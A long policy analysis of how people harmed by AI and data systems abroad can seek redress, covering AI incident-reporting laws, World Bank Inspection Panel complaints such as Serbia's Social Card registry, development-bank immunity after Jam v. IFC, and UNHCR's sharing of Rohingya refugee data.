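Suppose a child in Nigeria dies after the assistant advises the nurse to send him home, and the clinic suspects the advice was to blame. The first row of the table shows what would happen if he had died in the Netherlands. The duties in the first and third rows, except those under medical device law, begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | By when | Would anyone in Nigeria hear of it? |
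|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the child dies in a Dutch clinic | the Californian company | Dutch authority | 10 days after learning of the death | no |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | nobody | nobody | no deadline | no |
| EU AI Act, Article 75(1a), if the company built its own general-purpose model and also sells the assistant in the EU | arguably the company | EU AI Office | 10 days after learning of the death | no |
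| EU AI Act, Article 55, if the underlying model has systemic risk | arguably the model's maker | EU AI Office | without undue delay | no |
| California, SB 53 | nobody | nobody | no deadline | no |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | nobody | nobody | no deadline | no |
| OECD reporting framework | nobody, because it is voluntary | whomever a government chooses | each government decides | only if Nigeria adopts it |
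| Nigerian law | nobody has an AI-specific duty | nobody | no deadline | only if the clinic or family speaks up |

SB 53 would not require a report in this case. The triage company is very unlikely to have trained a frontier model, and even if its model came from a company that did, wrong medical advice is not one of the four events the law lists.

Under California law, a frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. This seems to allow it to inform a foreign authority if the people in danger are abroad. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the company nor the state has to publish the report.

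After a death in Rotterdam, the Dutch authority informs the Commission, but Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not require either of them to tell the governments of non-EU countries where the same product is used. The Nigerian clinics might still benefit as a side effect, because the company has to correct its system and may well send everyone the same update. But the families of children who had already died would not learn why they died.

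### Which countries have a reporting duty

Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how common incident-reporting duties are. Mengesha and colleagues state that, as of May, no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York required AI incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty "middle powers", places with influence over AI but no leading developer of their own. They name Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates as having no reporting duty, which might suggest that the other twelve have one.

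Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of incident reporting, counting recommendations, unpassed bills and plans as well as laws. They checked whether each one specified a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen state no consequence, and only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are the EU's Articles 73 and 75(1a), and the third is a Brazilian rule that requires courts to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours. France and Germany have no reporting duty of their own and rely on EU law.

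Outside the EU, the provisions fall short in different ways:

- Brazil's general AI bill would place a duty on developers, but the legislature has been considering it for more than three years. The rule for courts is in force, but it applies only within the judiciary.
- Japan's procurement guideline makes public bodies report AI incidents to another part of the government.
- India's 2026 rules oblige online platforms to report certain offences that another law already requires them to report. Its national cyber response team also expects notice within six hours of some security events, including attacks that use AI.
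- Israel's provisions bind deployers and financial bodies, mostly through older rules on money laundering and privacy.
- Australia and the United Kingdom have guidance without legal force. Singapore and Kenya have plans for a reporting system that does not yet operate.

South Korea's AI Framework Act requires operators of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the ministry the results of their safety work, but it does not require them to report individual incidents. The only Korean incident-reporting provision that Schwab and colleagues found is in voluntary guidelines that ask financial companies to tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident could threaten the wider financial system. A draft rule under the Act, which was out for consultation in the summer of 2026, may add a reporting duty for the largest models.

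Vietnam appears to be an exception, though it is not among the twenty middle powers and Mengesha and colleagues do not count it. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026 and appears to require developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents, and deployers and users to record and report them. If so, the claim that nobody outside the EU and two American states had such a duty was already out of date in May. The duty concerns AI activity in Vietnam, so it would not help the Nigerian family.

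The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Schwab and colleagues conclude that, outside the EU, no developer in their sample has a binding duty in force to report serious AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues are right about binding duties on developers, except in Vietnam, but they go too far in saying that no one else encourages reports, since several governments do so in guidance. Developers have a legal duty to report in the EU, California and apparently Vietnam, and are due to have one in New York.

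Nigeria may not get an incident-reporting duty soon. Schwab and colleagues included bills in their survey and recorded no such duty there, although they describe Nigeria as drafting some of the most demanding obligations for developers in their sample. If the digital economy bill passes in its present form, it would apparently give Nigeria an AI regulator but not require anyone to tell that regulator about a death.

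Some governments require AI incidents to be reported through existing channels, which saves time because the body receiving the reports is already set up and has powers over the companies. The disadvantage is that only the events those channels were designed for have to be reported. Nigeria's data protection law, for instance, requires notice of certain data breaches but not of bad medical advice from an AI system.

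Penalties are also disputed. Schwab and colleagues consider a duty unenforceable if breaching it has no consequence. India's 2025 AI guidelines attach no penalty to reports in a planned national database, so that companies have less reason to hide mistakes. Aviation has long applied a similar no-blame principle to safety investigations. That argument is persuasive for near misses, where nobody needs compensation, but weaker for deaths, because a developer abroad that risks nothing by staying silent may prefer silence to an investigation.

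Even the EU's reporting duty can miss an error shared by several systems. Each company or agency reports on its own system, and Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for combining the reports. If three triage tools all underestimate malaria, three developers might each see a few isolated errors. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's reports go to different bodies, with no mandate to combine or publish them.

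### Proposals for an international channel

Other fields handle cross-border warnings by treaty. Under a 1986 convention, a state where a nuclear accident occurs must notify the states that the accident could affect, and the International Health Regulations oblige governments to notify the World Health Organization of dangerous outbreaks. AI has nothing comparable. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit organisation, brought experts together to discuss what international institutions serious AI incidents would require. The proposals so far range from a shared reporting form to new duties for the United Nations, and they differ in who would receive a report from a Nigerian clinic and what the recipient would have to do.

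The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* contains 29 criteria for describing an incident, which governments can adapt to their own laws. If Nigeria and the Netherlands both used it, their authorities could compare a death in Kano with one in Rotterdam and perhaps notice that the same assistant was involved. The framework does not set up a body to receive reports, so each government decides where they go, and nobody has to act on them. It uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which includes human rights violations and harm to communities, so it would suit Fatima's case better than EU law does. However, it focuses on harm that has occurred and gives little attention to near misses. A common form is probably worth having before any treaty, because authorities cannot combine reports that describe the same event in incompatible terms.

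Gomez and colleagues propose a test for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The result is escalation, an alert to share information or offer support, or no action. The eight criteria include whether AI played a causal role, whether the incident is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it can spread across borders and whether it is irreversible. A few events, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, lead to escalation without proof of harm. When the researchers applied the test to ten documented incidents, five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action.

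A single death in Kano would probably fall below the severity threshold. It could still lead to an alert if other countries used the same assistant, and several deaths with a shared cause could count together. This is a clear advantage over Article 73, which covers incidents one at a time. But someone would have to notice the pattern, and Gomez and colleagues find that developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it. In the triage case, the company might not know which advice had done harm.

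The proposal does not specify which institution would receive an escalated incident or who would have to respond. The researchers designed it mainly for large-scale manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear threats. They acknowledge that severity scales lack good categories for psychological harm and do not account for vulnerable victims such as children. Wrongful refusals of benefits would be unlikely to be escalated, even if they affected thousands of families.

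**Computer incident response teams.** Another option is to extend the work of national computer incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks, to AI. Resolution 69 of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, commits it to helping countries, particularly developing ones, set up these teams and cooperate (ITU, 2021). Nigeria already has a national team, so the clinic would have somewhere to send a report, and the team would have counterparts abroad.

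The ITU can help the teams, but neither it nor a Nigerian team can order a Californian company to do anything. The teams' staff are also security specialists. *Incorporating AI incident reporting into telecommunications law and policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) covers AI failures that are not security breaches, such as a model that manages a phone network badly in poorer areas because it learned from data on richer ones. A triage error is the same kind of failure. Unless governments rewrote the teams' mandates and hired people who understand medicine or welfare, the teams would receive reports they could not assess.

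**The United Nations as coordinator.** Oweke argues that the UN is well placed to broker agreements among states on the use of AI in areas such as health, food security and development. UN members have set up two bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for debate. Neither body takes incident reports, and Oweke does not propose one that would. He argues that states need common rules on responsibility before they can apply them across borders. That is plausible, but a clinic with a suspicious death would have nobody to contact and no reporting threshold to show which harms qualify.

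Venturini and Meira want a permanent international mechanism for documenting AI-related harm, as a second pillar alongside the scientific panel. It need not be a new institution. Civil society groups, journalists, trade unions and researchers would supply the evidence, using shared standards. They would need independent funding, and their findings would go through formal channels to existing UN human rights bodies.

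This is the only proposal that starts with the people affected rather than with a company or a government. It would leave out the fewest harms, since it has no minimum severity and could include Fatima's refusals as well as a death. An advocacy group in Lagos could submit twenty similar cases from different clinics, which no law now obliges anyone to collect. UN human rights bodies can investigate and issue recommendations, mostly to states, so they could press Nigeria to supervise its clinics better or the United States to regulate its companies. But they cannot order the company to correct its model, and a process built on periodic reviews is slow for a fault that is sending children home today.

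A funder can act before any of these channels exists. The Dutch foundation could make its grant conditional on the company reporting every death or serious injury to the clinics, the Nigerian authorities and the foundation within ten days, and keeping a copy of the model version involved. The clinics would have to agree to follow up on patients they sent home. This condition would cover only one project and would depend on the foundation to enforce it, but it could take effect with the next grant.

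## Complaints to a development bank, and the Serbian welfare registry case

People harmed by a World Bank project can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel, so they do not have to rely only on conditions in a contract. The Bank's board created the panel in 1993, after campaigns by communities that had lost homes and livelihoods to dams and other Bank projects. It was the first independent accountability mechanism, meaning a complaints office inside a development bank that answers to the bank's board rather than its management.

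By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints, or about six a year, according to *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*, an article by Bradlow and another law professor, David Hunter, who both helped set up the Panel. Its cases typically involve people displaced by a dam, a road or a pipeline. A 2024 complaint from Serbia was about a computer system that helps decide who receives welfare, so it shows how well a procedure designed for construction projects works for software.

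### What the Panel can examine

The Panel judges whether the Bank seriously breached its own policies and whether the breach harmed the people complaining. This compliance review covers only the funder. Under the Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025), the Panel does not investigate the borrowing government, and it has no power over the company that built a system. It cannot halt a project. It also cannot take complaints about procurement, so it would reject, without investigating, a claim that a ministry had bought its software from an incompetent supplier.

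The government's conduct can still matter indirectly. If a loan agreement obliges a ministry to run an appeals system and the Bank never checks that it does, the Panel can examine the Bank's failure to check.

The Panel has three members of different nationalities. They serve a single five-year term and may not work for the World Bank Group afterwards, so they have little to gain from pleasing its managers.

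### From a complaint to a decision

1. Two or more people in the borrowing country who believe that a project has harmed them, or is likely to, write to the Panel. They can write in their own language and ask the Panel to keep their names secret. A local organisation can write for them, but a foreign one can do so only in exceptional cases and with the board's agreement.
2. They must write within 15 months of the loan's closing date. For projects that the board approved before 8 September 2020, they must write before the loan closes and before the Bank has paid out 95 percent of it.
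3. Somebody must already have raised the problem with the Bank's management and given it a reasonable chance to respond.
4. The Panel has 15 business days to check these conditions and to decide whether the project could plausibly have caused the harm. It then registers the complaint, refuses it or asks for more information.
5. Management has 21 business days to reply.
6. The Panel has another 21 business days to recommend for or against an investigation, and it normally visits the country. It considers how serious the harm is, whether the project plausibly caused it, and whether management has dealt with it or offered to. At this stage it may not judge whether the Bank broke its policies.
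7. The recommendation goes to the board and takes effect after 10 business days unless a director asks for a discussion.
8. If the board approves an investigation, the complainants and the government can first try to settle with the help of a neutral Bank office, for up to a year and a half according to the Inspection Panel's *How to File a Complaint (Request for Inspection)*. Otherwise the Panel investigates, which usually takes about six months. Management then has six weeks to propose an action plan for the board to approve.

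The time limits in steps 4 to 7 add up to 67 business days, or a little over three months, but real cases take longer. The board approved an investigation of a forest project in Uganda 147 days after the complaint, according to the dates in the Inspection Panel's *World Bank Board Approves Panel Recommendation to Investigate Uganda Climate-Smart Development Project* (2026). The Serbian complaint took 627 days and ended without an investigation.

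The 15-month limit starts when the loan ends, not when the harm occurs. This makes sense for a dam, which people notice by the time the money has been spent, but software can go into use late and spread slowly. Serbia's registry did not reach the last municipalities until September 2023, so people there had about six months to be harmed, learn that the World Bank was involved and file a complaint.

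Complainants must approach management first, which gives the Bank a chance to solve a problem quickly, but this condition is easy to miss. The Inspection Panel (2026) refused to register a complaint about a river project because the Panel had too little evidence that anyone had raised the problem with management. The obstacle is greater for a family with a welfare problem, since the obvious place to complain is the local welfare office. The Serbian complainants said they had seen nothing that disclosed the Bank's support for the programme.

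### Serbia's Social Card registry

In April 2021 the Bank approved a development policy loan of 82.6 million euros to Serbia. Loans of this type go into a government's general budget after the government has adopted agreed reforms. One of the eight reforms was a law that set up the Social Card registry. The Bank paid out the whole sum in December 2021 and the registry started work in March 2022, so the Bank had no part of the loan left to withhold by the time anyone could lose a benefit because of the registry.

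The registry gathers data on welfare recipients from the tax office, the police ministry, the pension fund, the land registry and other bodies. *A System Adverse to the Poor* (Trifković, Marinković and colleagues, 2025) reports that it holds more than 135 items of data, including some that have no bearing on eligibility for the main benefit, such as ethnicity and where a marriage was registered. The registry compares the data with the eligibility rules and alerts a social worker when they don't match. Unlike Takaful's formula, it does not rank households, and the social worker is supposed to check the alert and make the decision.

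In practice many social workers defer to the alert. Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* describes recipients whose social workers told them it was "the new system from Belgrade that decided". Amnesty interviewed 21 people who had lost support. One was Mirjana, whose daughter died in February 2023. A human rights group paid 20,000 dinars (about 170 euros) into her account to help with the funeral. The registry counted the gift as income, and the welfare office stopped her benefit. Another recipient, Bogdan, lost his benefit because of 90,000 dinars in a bank account, although he said he had no account.

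Outdated car records caused similar mistakes. Many Roma sell worn-out cars to scrap dealers, who often avoid tax by not transferring the title, so the seller still owns several cars on paper. Social workers knew this and could ignore the records, but they now have much less discretion to do so.

Someone who loses the benefit has 15 days to appeal and gets no payment during the appeal. Anyone who misses the deadline must wait three months to apply again. The registry also responds faster to a rise in income than to a fall. It flags a man for review if he earns a little extra one month, but does not put him back on the list if he earns nothing the next month.

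Amnesty's interviews, like those in Jordan, cannot show how common these faults are. The complaint to the Panel put the number of people affected at about 44,000, which is evidently the fall in the total number of recipients. That total fell by 44,106, or about a fifth, from 211,266 on 1 February 2022, a month before the registry started, to 167,160 at the end of 2023.

That number includes people who found work, moved away or died, and people whom the registry correctly found ineligible, so it does not measure wrongful removals. New recipients also replaced some of those who lost their benefits. In *The Social Card Registry in Serbia*, Sesar calls for Serbia to pause the registry. She estimates that thousands of people lost benefits because of it, but acknowledges that the ministry's data cannot show how many.

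The timing suggests that the registry had a large effect. The number of people receiving the benefit fell by 28,493 in the first eleven months and by 15,613 in 2023. A 11 Initiative's *Social Card continues to push poor people out* (2026) reports that more than 60,000 people had lost the benefit after four years, but only 2,756 of them in the last year. A one-off check of old records would produce a large early drop like this, whether the people it removed were ineligible or merely had bad records.

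Serbia also had a financial reason not to look closely at whether removals were correct. Trifković and colleagues report that the registry cost more than 656 million dinars between 2022 and August 2024. The full benefit for one person was 11,445 dinars a month in 2023, so 44,106 fewer recipients would save up to 505 million dinars a month. Even if the average payment was only a third of the full amount, the savings would have covered the registry's cost in about four months. It is legitimate to save money by removing ineligible people, but the ministry also saves money when it removes eligible people, so it has little incentive to search for errors.

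### Six people and four allegations

A 11 Initiative, a human rights organisation in Belgrade, complained on behalf of six people, some of them Roma, with Amnesty as its adviser. The Inspection Panel's *Notice of Registration of a Request for Inspection* (2024) sets out four allegations:

- people wrongly lost benefits because the registry misclassified or miscalculated their income;
- the government passed the law without public consultation and kept the algorithm secret;
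- appeals were hard to make and took months, and social workers could not correct errors in the system;
- the registry discriminated against Roma and collected more personal data than it needed.

A 11 had been trying to get the algorithm since June 2022 through Serbia's freedom of information law. The ministry refused twice. Its reasons included information security, copyright and trade secrecy, as well as the claim that the registry does not really process personal data, which is hard to believe given what the registry holds. The national commissioner for information and data protection annulled both refusals and ordered the ministry to decide again, according to A 11 Initiative's *The continuing saga*. The commissioner asked the ministry to explain why secrecy mattered more than the public's right to know if it still wanted to keep the source code secret.

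Management told the Panel that the registry only brings existing data together for welfare offices to check, that it is not an AI system that decides who gets benefits, and that it adds no new conditions for receiving them. The Bank's critics accept some of this. Sesar writes that the registry does not make algorithmic decisions and describes it as fairly rudimentary and semi-automated. Whether the registry is an AI system would matter under the EU AI Act, which applies only to AI systems, but it matters much less here because the Panel can examine any Bank-financed project, whether or not it uses AI.

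### What happened in 627 days

| Date | Event | Days since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2024 | A 11 files the complaint on the last permitted day | 0 |
| 27 August 2024 | The Panel registers it | 149 |
| 27 September 2024 | Management replies that the registry did not cause the harm | 180 |
| 12 November 2024 | The Panel recommends investigating two of the four allegations | 226 |
| 28 May 2025 | Management offers a list of actions | 423 |
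| 17 October 2025 | The Panel defers its decision for up to nine months | 565 |
| 4 December 2025 | Management reports on its actions | 613 |
| 18 December 2025 | The board approves a new recommendation not to investigate | 627 |

The first delay was over whether anyone had raised the problem with the Bank. Management said that the emails A 11 provided were between Amnesty and the Serbian government, with the Bank only copied in. Amnesty says that it formally approached the Bank five times while preparing its report and got no answer. The Panel did not settle the dispute, but suspended registration so that A 11 could meet management, which it did on 30 July. This took almost five months but probably saved the complaint, because the deadline for filing a new one had passed.

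After visiting Serbia in October 2024, the Panel recommended an investigation into whether the Bank had done enough to assess if the registry could cause serious social harm through wrongful exclusions and slow, inaccessible appeals. The Panel left out the allegations about secrecy, discrimination and data collection, so even a full investigation would not have directly examined whether Serbia should publish the algorithm.

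The current procedures give the board ten business days to object to a recommendation. This one went 401 days without a decision and then lapsed, because the Panel replaced it with the opposite advice. In between, according to the Inspection Panel, board members prompted several informal exchanges, and management then proposed actions on the two allegations. The Inspection Panel's *Board Approves Panel Recommendation Not to Investigate* lists what management had done by December 2025:

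- It held workshops with civil society organisations, most of them representing Roma people, on the lessons of the registry.
- It supported training for officials who oversee the social workers using the registry.
- It produced analysis of social assistance in Serbia.

Management also reported that Bank staff who work on this type of loan must take training in environmental and social checks.

None of these actions restored a benefit, reopened a refusal or paid arrears. Some people got their benefits back through appeals in Serbia. A provincial authority reversed several decisions after A 11 helped people challenge them. Mirjana won on her second attempt, also with A 11's help, but Sesar reports that the government never paid her for the months in between.

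### The case for each side

The Bank mainly argues that the eligibility rules, not the registry, decide who gets the benefit. Serbia's income limit was low before 2022 and stayed low. If the registry shows that a recipient earns more than the limit, she loses a benefit she was not legally entitled to, and the money can go to someone who qualifies. According to the Bank's own completion report on the loan, the registry found eligible people who had been missed as well as ineligible people who were being paid. Amnesty agrees that applicants now have less paperwork to collect. Serbia also assessed the data protection risks before passing the law and gave the Bank that assessment.

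A 11 answers that the same rules can have different results when officials apply them to different data. A Roma man with two scrapped cars in his name might have kept his benefit in 2021 because his social worker knew the cars were gone. In 2023 he could lose it under the same rule. So the registry can add no new conditions and still cause people who qualify to lose benefits. The Panel evidently found the link plausible enough to recommend an investigation. A data protection assessment would not have covered this risk, because secure, lawfully collected data can still list cars that no longer exist.

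The stronger defence of the Bank is that an investigation could have achieved little. The Bank had paid out the loan years earlier, and the Panel cannot give orders to a Serbian ministry. A critical report would have led to an action plan from the same management, and Serbia could have refused any step that needed its cooperation. Training could begin sooner, and it is a sensible response to social workers who trust the computer too much.

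But the Panel had recommended investigating wrongful exclusions and slow appeals, and management's actions offered little to people who had already suffered from either, since workshops would not speed up their appeals. The Panel's procedures let it accept management's actions instead of investigating if they may adequately deal with the complaint, taking the complainants' view into account. Because it accepted them, the Panel never made a finding on whether the Bank had properly considered that a registry could exclude the wrong people. Such a finding would have been useful in other countries where the Bank promotes registries of this kind.

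According to the A 11 Initiative, the European Commission's November 2025 report on Serbia called for the registry to be revised, with transparent algorithms, effective remedies and strong oversight. The Commission has some leverage because Serbia is a candidate for EU membership, but it too can only press the government to act.

### The Ecuadorian census

The Panel took a stricter view of cause and effect in a complaint about Ecuador. The government received 80 million dollars from the Bank to modernise its statistics, including a census that the pandemic had delayed. In 2024 six Ecuadorian organisations complained that the statistics office had not properly consulted marginalised groups or let people self-identify, as the project documents required. They said the census had therefore undercounted Indigenous and Afro-Ecuadorian people, LGBTI+ people and households headed by women, and that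 these groups would lose public money and political influence.

The Inspection Panel saw a possible link between the project's failings and the undercount but did not recommend an investigation. It reasoned that governments base policy on more than a census, and it treated the LGBTI+ complaint as being about expectations rather than harm from the project. The Panel announced on 28 January 2025 that the board had agreed.

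The Bank Information Center's *Statement on the Inspection Panel’s Recommendation to Not Investigate* (2025) objects that Ecuadorian law requires the government to use official population data when it distributes public funds. The Center, a campaign group that had supported the complaint, warns that the Bank could now deny responsibility whenever a government decision comes between the Bank's project and the harm.

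That warning goes further than the Panel's reasoning, but the risk is real for AI. Many AI systems only advise. In the triage case a nurse decides whether to send a child home, and in Serbia a social worker decides whether to stop a benefit. If that human decision were enough to break the link, few such systems would come before the Panel, but the Serbian recommendation suggests that it is not enough. A registry alert can lead to one identifiable person losing a benefit, whereas an undercount affects a whole group through later budgets. Nobody can tell which family lost what because of an undercount. The Panel is therefore probably more open to a complaint about software that acts on individuals than to one about flawed statistics, even if the statistics harm more people.

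### Why the Bank's privacy review does not help

Anyone who thinks the Bank has mishandled their personal data can complain through a separate procedure to the Bank's Chief Data Privacy Officer. If they are dissatisfied, they can go to the External Privacy Review Panel, which considers the case afresh. The Bank's president appoints the panel's three members, who meet twice a year for up to a week.

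The procedure covers only personal data that the World Bank itself processes, because the policy behind it governs the Bank's own use of data. The Serbian ministry runs the registry and holds the records, so Bogdan could not use the procedure to correct a bank balance recorded there, even though a World Bank loan had supported the law that created the registry. If the Bank obtained a copy of the records for its own research, he could presumably complain about how it handled the copy. To correct the original records, he has to go to the Serbian authorities, including the commissioner who overruled the ministry on the algorithm.

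### One complaints office for the whole World Bank Group

The Panel will soon merge with two other World Bank Group offices, after a vote by the Group's boards on 8 June 2026. One, the Dispute Resolution Service, handles settlements between complainants and governments. The other, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, takes complaints about the Group's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), and its insurance arm. The World Bank (2026) promises that the new office will report directly to the boards and will be easier for complainants to use, and that standards will not fall. The existing offices continue their work for now, and the merger does not affect pending cases.

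A good argument for a single office is that the Group's institutions increasingly work together. Bradlow, despite his worries about independence, agrees that it can be unclear whose policies apply to a joint project. Suppose the IFC invests in a software company and the World Bank lends a ministry the money to buy the company's product. Today a family harmed by the software would have to bring separate complaints about the loan and the investment, under different rules. A single office could examine both the developer's financing and the deployer's.

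The main objection to a single office with one head is that it is easier to influence. Three Panel members from different countries have to agree or publish their disagreement, and Bradlow and Hunter argue that such a group resists pressure better than one person. They proposed a compliance office under a three-member panel and a separate office for settling disputes. The board instead chose a single office under a director general, and the Bank has not yet written the policy that will determine how much of the three-member model remains.

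Critics also distrust the merger process. In the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), Dustin Schäfer of the German campaign group Urgewald objects that the Bank published its task force's final report only after the vote. More than 50 organisations have asked for a role in choosing the new head, and the Ombudsman's rules have long given civil society such a role. The Inspection Panel announced the recruitment on 3 August 2026.

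About two weeks after the merger vote, the board made a decision that supports the critics. The Ombudsman had investigated a 2022 complaint about IFC investments in six Cambodian microfinance lenders and found that the IFC had broken its own sustainability rules, and that borrowers had lost land and gone hungry because of predatory lending. The board set the findings aside on the ground that the rules do not govern microfinance. It let the IFC adopt a plan that does not fully address the Ombudsman's recommendations, and it barred the office from taking further complaints about microfinance. TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) reports that the head of the office resigned. Both that article and Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability System* (2026) call the decision unprecedented. They come from advocates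 for people harmed by development projects, who have an interest in strong complaints offices.

A board is entitled to interpret its own rules, and experts disagree about whether the sustainability rules cover microfinance. But this board issued its interpretation after a finding against the IFC, and then barred complaints from people who had not yet filed one. If a microfinance lender with IFC money used AI software to decide who may borrow and on what terms, the ban might also prevent its customers from complaining to the Ombudsman about those decisions.

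The merger does not address a weakness shown by the Serbian and Cambodian cases. The complaints offices are independent of management but not of the boards that receive their reports. A board can set a finding aside, as happened with the Cambodian lenders. In the Serbian case, board members prompted informal exchanges, and the investigation never began. The new office will report to the same boards, and a three-member panel would not prevent either outcome. It would help more if a recommendation to investigate took effect automatically after a fixed time, and if the board could reject an action plan but not a finding.

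Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel, who co-wrote the TriplePundit article, argued in Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank establishes task force to evaluate merger* (2025) that the merger should produce a stronger system that does more to restore people's livelihoods. Campaigners also want complainants to receive money directly, according to Devex's *Will the World Bank's accountability structure overhaul weaken it?*. By September 2026, Amoako and her co-author were arguing that the Bank had come to treat accountability as an obstacle to efficiency.

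The World Bank has agreed with the Asian Development Bank and others that some jointly financed projects will follow only one lender's standards. People harmed by such a project can then complain only to that lender. A family that knows a foreign bank helped pay for an AI system would still have to find out which lender's standards the project follows.

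## Funders with legal immunity or no complaints office

Development banks are unusual among funders in having complaints offices. A refugee agency, an aid ministry or a private foundation may have none, so people harmed by a system it paid for may consider suing. If the funder is an international organisation, a court will often refuse to hear the case because of immunity, which legally protects states and international organisations from lawsuits. The usual justification is that an organisation owned by many states could not work if the courts of any one of them could overrule it.

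### The power plant in Gujarat

The leading case on suing a development bank began with a coal-fired power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. The IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, lent money for the plant on condition that its Indian owner met environmental standards. Local residents, a local government body and a fishworkers' organisation sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. They alleged that the plant had damaged their environment, health and livelihoods, and that the IFC had paid out the money without making sure the owner met the standards.

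A U.S. federal court dismissed *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (IFC) in 2016 because precedent gave international organisations almost absolute immunity. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that in 2019. A 1945 statute gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments, which the IFC argued meant the near-complete immunity governments had in 1945. But Congress narrowed the immunity of foreign governments in 1976, and the court held that the immunity of international organisations had narrowed with it. The vote was 7 to 1 (Kim 2019, *The Supreme Court Rules in Jam v. International Finance Corporation*).

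Since 1976, people have been able to sue a foreign government in the United States over some of its commercial activities. The suit must be "based upon" commercial activity in the United States, an act there connected with commercial activity elsewhere, or an act abroad with a direct effect in the United States. The Indian claimants could now argue that lending money was a commercial activity, and they relied on the first two grounds, but they still lost because of where the harm happened.

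*Jam v. International Finance Corporation (IFC)* (2021) concerned harm from a plant in India that the IFC had financed. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said judges must find the "gravamen", or core, of a suit. It relied on a 2015 Supreme Court case about a woman who bought a rail pass from an American travel agent and was hurt by a train in Austria. Selling her the pass was not wrongful, so the core of her case was the accident. The appeals court reasoned that the IFC's payments would not have been wrongful either if the plant had harmed nobody, so the core of the case was in India and the IFC was immune.

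The claimants' first main argument was that a court should look only at what the IFC itself did, all of it in Washington, and ignore the conduct of the company in India. The D.C. Circuit found nothing in the statute that required this. Their second was that the treaty that created the IFC says people may bring actions against it. The judges were bound by an earlier ruling in the same case that this did not waive immunity from these claims. On 25 April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear a second appeal, as SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* records.

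### A claim over a funded AI system

Suppose the IFC lends the Californian company the money to develop its triage assistant, on condition that the company tests it on Nigerian patients' records. The company skips the test, the IFC pays anyway, and a child in Kano dies after bad advice. If the family sues the IFC for careless supervision, the reasoning in *Jam* is a serious obstacle, since approving a loan for medical software harms nobody by itself. The broken condition would probably not help the family either, because the Indian claimants in *Jam* also sued as intended beneficiaries of the loan contract, and the court dismissed that claim along with the others.

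The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Jam v. IFC* explains that such cases are difficult because the defendant's conduct is not the most direct cause of the injury. A funder of AI is nearly always in that position. But one difference between the two cases might help the family. The company in Gujarat built and ran its plant in India, whereas the Californian company trained its model and skipped the test in California. The appeals court insisted that a third party's conduct counts when judges look for the core of a suit. This placed the core of the Indian case abroad, but it could place much of the core of the family's case in the United States.

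The IFC would reply that the nurse acted on the advice in Nigeria and the child died there. It would also argue that the exception still requires a commercial activity or act by the IFC in the United States. The question seems open, because the appeals court stressed that its decision was limited to the complaint before it and did not require a funder to have committed the last harmful act. A claim would be stronger if the funder had made the technical mistake itself, for example if bank staff in Washington had chosen the weights in a benefits formula. Even then, a judge might regard helping a government to pay benefits as public work rather than commerce.

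The 2019 ruling does not help with a claim against the United Nations. A 1946 convention, which the United States has joined, gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity in a particular case. The convention also requires the UN to provide some other way of settling private disputes. People harmed by a UN agency's data system therefore depend heavily on the agency's own complaints procedure.

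### The Rohingya registration

The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, has registered hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority who fled persecution in Myanmar, in camps in Bangladesh. In June 2018 it began a joint registration with the Bangladeshi government, collecting fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of each family's origins. Bangladesh then issued the "Smart Cards" that refugees need for food, health care and other services, and sent refugees' details to Myanmar so that Myanmar could decide whom to accept back.

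Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) draws on interviews with 24 refugees and 20 others, such as aid workers and lawyers. All but one of the refugees said that UNHCR staff had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar when they registered. The other said he was asked but did not think he could refuse and still get the card. Another man found a box on his printed receipt, marked "yes", that permitted the sharing. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. Twenty-one of the refugees later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all of them hid in other camps for fear that Bangladesh would send them back.

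Bangladesh submitted at least 830,000 names between 2018 and 2021. Not all of them can have come from UNHCR's data, because Bangladesh had run its own registration in 2017. UNHCR told the investigators that it played no part in drawing up the lists, but that the lists sent from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration, including thumbprint images.

UNHCR already had rules against much of what the refugees described:

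- Staff had to tell people, in a language they understood, why UNHCR wanted their data and who else would receive it.
- UNHCR had to assess the risks to data protection before any transfer arrangement that could harm the people concerned.
- Its global guidelines said that it should not share information on individual cases with the authorities of a refugee's country of origin.
- Its handbook on repatriation warned against linking registration with return, since refugees might think that they had to agree to return in order to get aid.

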